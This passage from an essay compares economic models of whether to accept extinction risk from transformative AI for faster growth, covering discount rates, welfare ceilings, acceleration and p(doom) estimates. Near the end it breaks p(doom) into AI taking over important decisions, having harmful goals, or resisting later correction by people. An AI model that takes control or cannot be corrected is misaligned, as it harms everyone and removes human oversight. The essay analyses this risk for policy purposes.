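e^(−hT) × N × u(c₀e^(gT)) / δ.

Since 1/δ multiplies the whole expression, it doesn't affect which T is best. The gain and the loss both last for all future time, so discounting shrinks them equally. In the safety research example, by contrast, people pay now and most of the benefit comes later.

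What matters instead is how much people value a year of life compared with a year's consumption. Call this ratio v. Society should go on using the AI until

h × v = g.

Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. With his figures for g and h, society should continue developing AI until v reaches 10. The η in the Ramsey formula determines how soon that happens.

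| η | Years of use | Consumption rises by a factor of | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With an η of 1, society should accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1, society should not use the AI at all, at any η in the table, because the expected harm would outweigh the benefit of growth from the start.

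### A ceiling on welfare

The results differ so much because welfare has no upper limit when η is 1, but does have one when η is higher. Take an average American's present consumption as 1. With an η of 2 and Jones's value of life, the welfare of someone who consumes c is

7 − 1/c.

An average American today has a welfare of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise that above 7. Since the gain is at most a sixth, even unlimited wealth could not justify a chance of extinction above 1 in 7. With an η of 3, the highest chance it could justify is 1 in 13. If welfare has no ceiling, enough wealth can justify any risk of extinction short of certainty.

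This resembles the thought behind the needs argument, that extra wealth does little for people who already have enough. Here too the lower value depends on how much people consume and not on when they live, so the ceiling is a reason to be cautious about risking extinction for the sake of abundance, but no reason to adopt a positive δ. (The caution also depends on treating life at the present standard as good, since the formula gives it a value of 6 and extinction a value of zero.)

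Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to take such gambles. Someone with a quarter of average American consumption has a welfare of 3, which unlimited wealth would more than double, so it would be worth a risk of up to 4 in 7. However, his formula is unreliable at low incomes. It implies that life is worse than death below a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and a great many people who live on less than that would disagree.

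The ceiling also does not apply to years of life. Jones finds that much larger risks could be acceptable if AI cured diseases as well as making people rich. Suppose a woman has 40 years left and would have 80 with AI. If she considers only her own life and does not discount, she might accept up to a 50 percent chance of immediate extinction. At a δ of 3 percent she would accept only 23 percent, because the extra years come late. If she also cares about later generations, the risk she would accept depends on whether longer lives would mean more people alive at any one time. With a constant population, doubling lifespans halves the number of births, so longer lives add nothing to total welfare that could offset the risk.

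### When growth takes time

Jones's simple model leaves out the growth that people could expect without AI. *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a forum post that builds on his work, finds that including this growth weakens the case for accepting high risks, which makes sense because people who will get richer anyway have less to gain from AI.

Growiec and Prettner, who also proposed the Paradox of Doom, include such growth and let it happen gradually, so δ matters again. They imagine a planner choosing on humanity's behalf between a safe world without transformative AI, where consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year, and a dangerous one where consumption grows much faster. The table shows how much risk the planner would accept for 30 percent annual growth.

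| What the planner accepts | δ = 0.2% | δ = 1% | δ = 3% | δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of immediate extinction, η = 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| Chance of immediate extinction, η = 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| Certain extinction, but no sooner than, η = 1 | 267 years | 85 years | 42 years | 30 years |
| Certain extinction, but no sooner than, η = 1.5 | 3,567 years | 613 years | 196 years | 118 years |

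A low δ can favour taking more risk. In the first row, a planner who cares more about later people accepts a greater risk of immediate extinction, because the benefits of faster growth accumulate over centuries. With an η of 1.5 the effect mostly reverses, because people would get close to the ceiling even without AI and a patient planner loses little by forgoing it. A high δ is most dangerous when extinction comes late. At a δ of 3 percent and an η of 1, the planner would build an AI system that was certain to kill everyone in 42 years.

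Growiec and Prettner conclude from the tiny risks in the second row that society should avoid transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe. But those risks follow from an implausibly high value of life. Growiec and Prettner set welfare at zero when consumption is at a bare minimum, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With an η of 1.5, people today already have 99.5 percent of the highest possible welfare, and a year of life is worth more than 400 years of consumption. Jones's figure, based on what American agencies use, is 6. With an η of 1, Growiec and Prettner's assumptions give about 11, which is much closer. If η is 1.5 but a year of life is worth six years of consumption, unlimited wealth would justify a risk of up to 1 in 4. A ceiling on welfare is a good reason for caution, but for much less than they recommend.

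Growiec and Prettner also calculate what safety would be worth if nobody could stop AI development. With an η of 1 and a δ of 3 percent, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. At a δ of 1 percent the figure is 98 percent, and at 5 percent it is 81 percent. The figure varies little with δ because the payments last as long as the benefit does. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. It probably does invest too little, but people's willingness to pay for complete safety is not evidence that more spending could achieve it.

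### Getting through the danger faster

In a third group of models, slowing AI down is not necessarily the safest course. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell 2024) builds on the growth model in which a richer society moves its workers and research into safety, and focuses on the total chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Faster development may raise the risk in the short run, but Aschenbrenner and Trammell argue that it typically lowers the total chance, because society spends less time at each level of technology and people become willing to give up more consumption for safety as they get richer.

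To illustrate the first reason, suppose the risk of extinction is 0.2 percent a year during a dangerous stage of technology that lasts 50 years. The total risk is 9.5 percent. If development is twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is 4.9 percent. A newer version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster development would make people richer and safer.

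This works only if the danger depends on which technologies exist, not on how quickly people develop them. The December 2024 version, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, makes exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases in which acceleration itself adds to the risk. AI may well be such a case, because companies racing each other have less time to test their systems, and safety researchers have half as long to find solutions if development goes twice as fast.

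Even where acceleration does lower the total risk, δ affects whether it is worthwhile. Suppose it adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction in year 10 and removes three points in year 100. Leaving aside the extra consumption, this is an improvement only if

3 × e^(−90δ) > 1,

which means a δ below about 1.2 percent. The second of the two reasons also depends on δ, because a society that discounts steeply puts less value on its future and will spend less to protect it.

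### How little anyone knows about the risk

All these calculations start from a probability that nobody can measure. Growiec and Prettner divide p(doom), the usual name for the chance of an AI catastrophe, into four parts. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the important decisions with probability p₂. Its goals are harmful from the start with probability p₃. If they are not, people may still be unable to correct them when something goes wrong later, which has probability p₄. Then

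p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Someone who knew nothing and put each part at one half would get 19 percent. The published estimates that Growiec and Prettner collect range from below 0.01 percent, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95 percent, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 0.38 percent. These estimates differ by a factor of almost 10,000, while moving δ between 0.1 and 3 percent changes the value of the safety research by a factor of forty. If LeCun or the superforecasters are right, no research could lower the risk by one percentage point, because the risk is already smaller than that.

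Growiec and Prettner argue that even LeCun's estimate would justify giving up at least 10 percent of consumption every year. But they assume that AI has already taken over, and that there is then a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 percent chance of extinction after 50 years. They leave out the chance of a takeover, which is only 1 in 200 in their own illustration of LeCun's view.

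Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates "the most speculative" of those they use. They rely on Toby Ord's figure of 10 percent for the next century, which he got by multiplying a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by a 20 percent chance that it leads to existential catastrophe. They spread the combined risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war evenly over ten decades, although they acknowledge that the most dangerous years for AI may be more than a decade away. Jones's published model is also sensitive to the risk estimate, and lowering it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent cuts the best level of spending from 15.8 percent of GDP to zero.

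Even an average that gives LeCun's figure 90 percent of the weight and Ord's 10 percent puts the risk at about 1 percent, so disagreement is not a reason to use the lowest estimate. A government most needs to know how far a particular programme would lower the risk, but there is even less evidence about that. If a research programme would lower the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point and the danger is ten years away, the reduction is worth 36 days of world welfare at a δ of 0.1 percent and about 22 hours at 3 percent. The world produces more than $200 billion of goods and services in 22 hours, so even at 3 percent the programme could justify a very large budget, though it would be worth nothing at either rate if it did not lower the risk at all.
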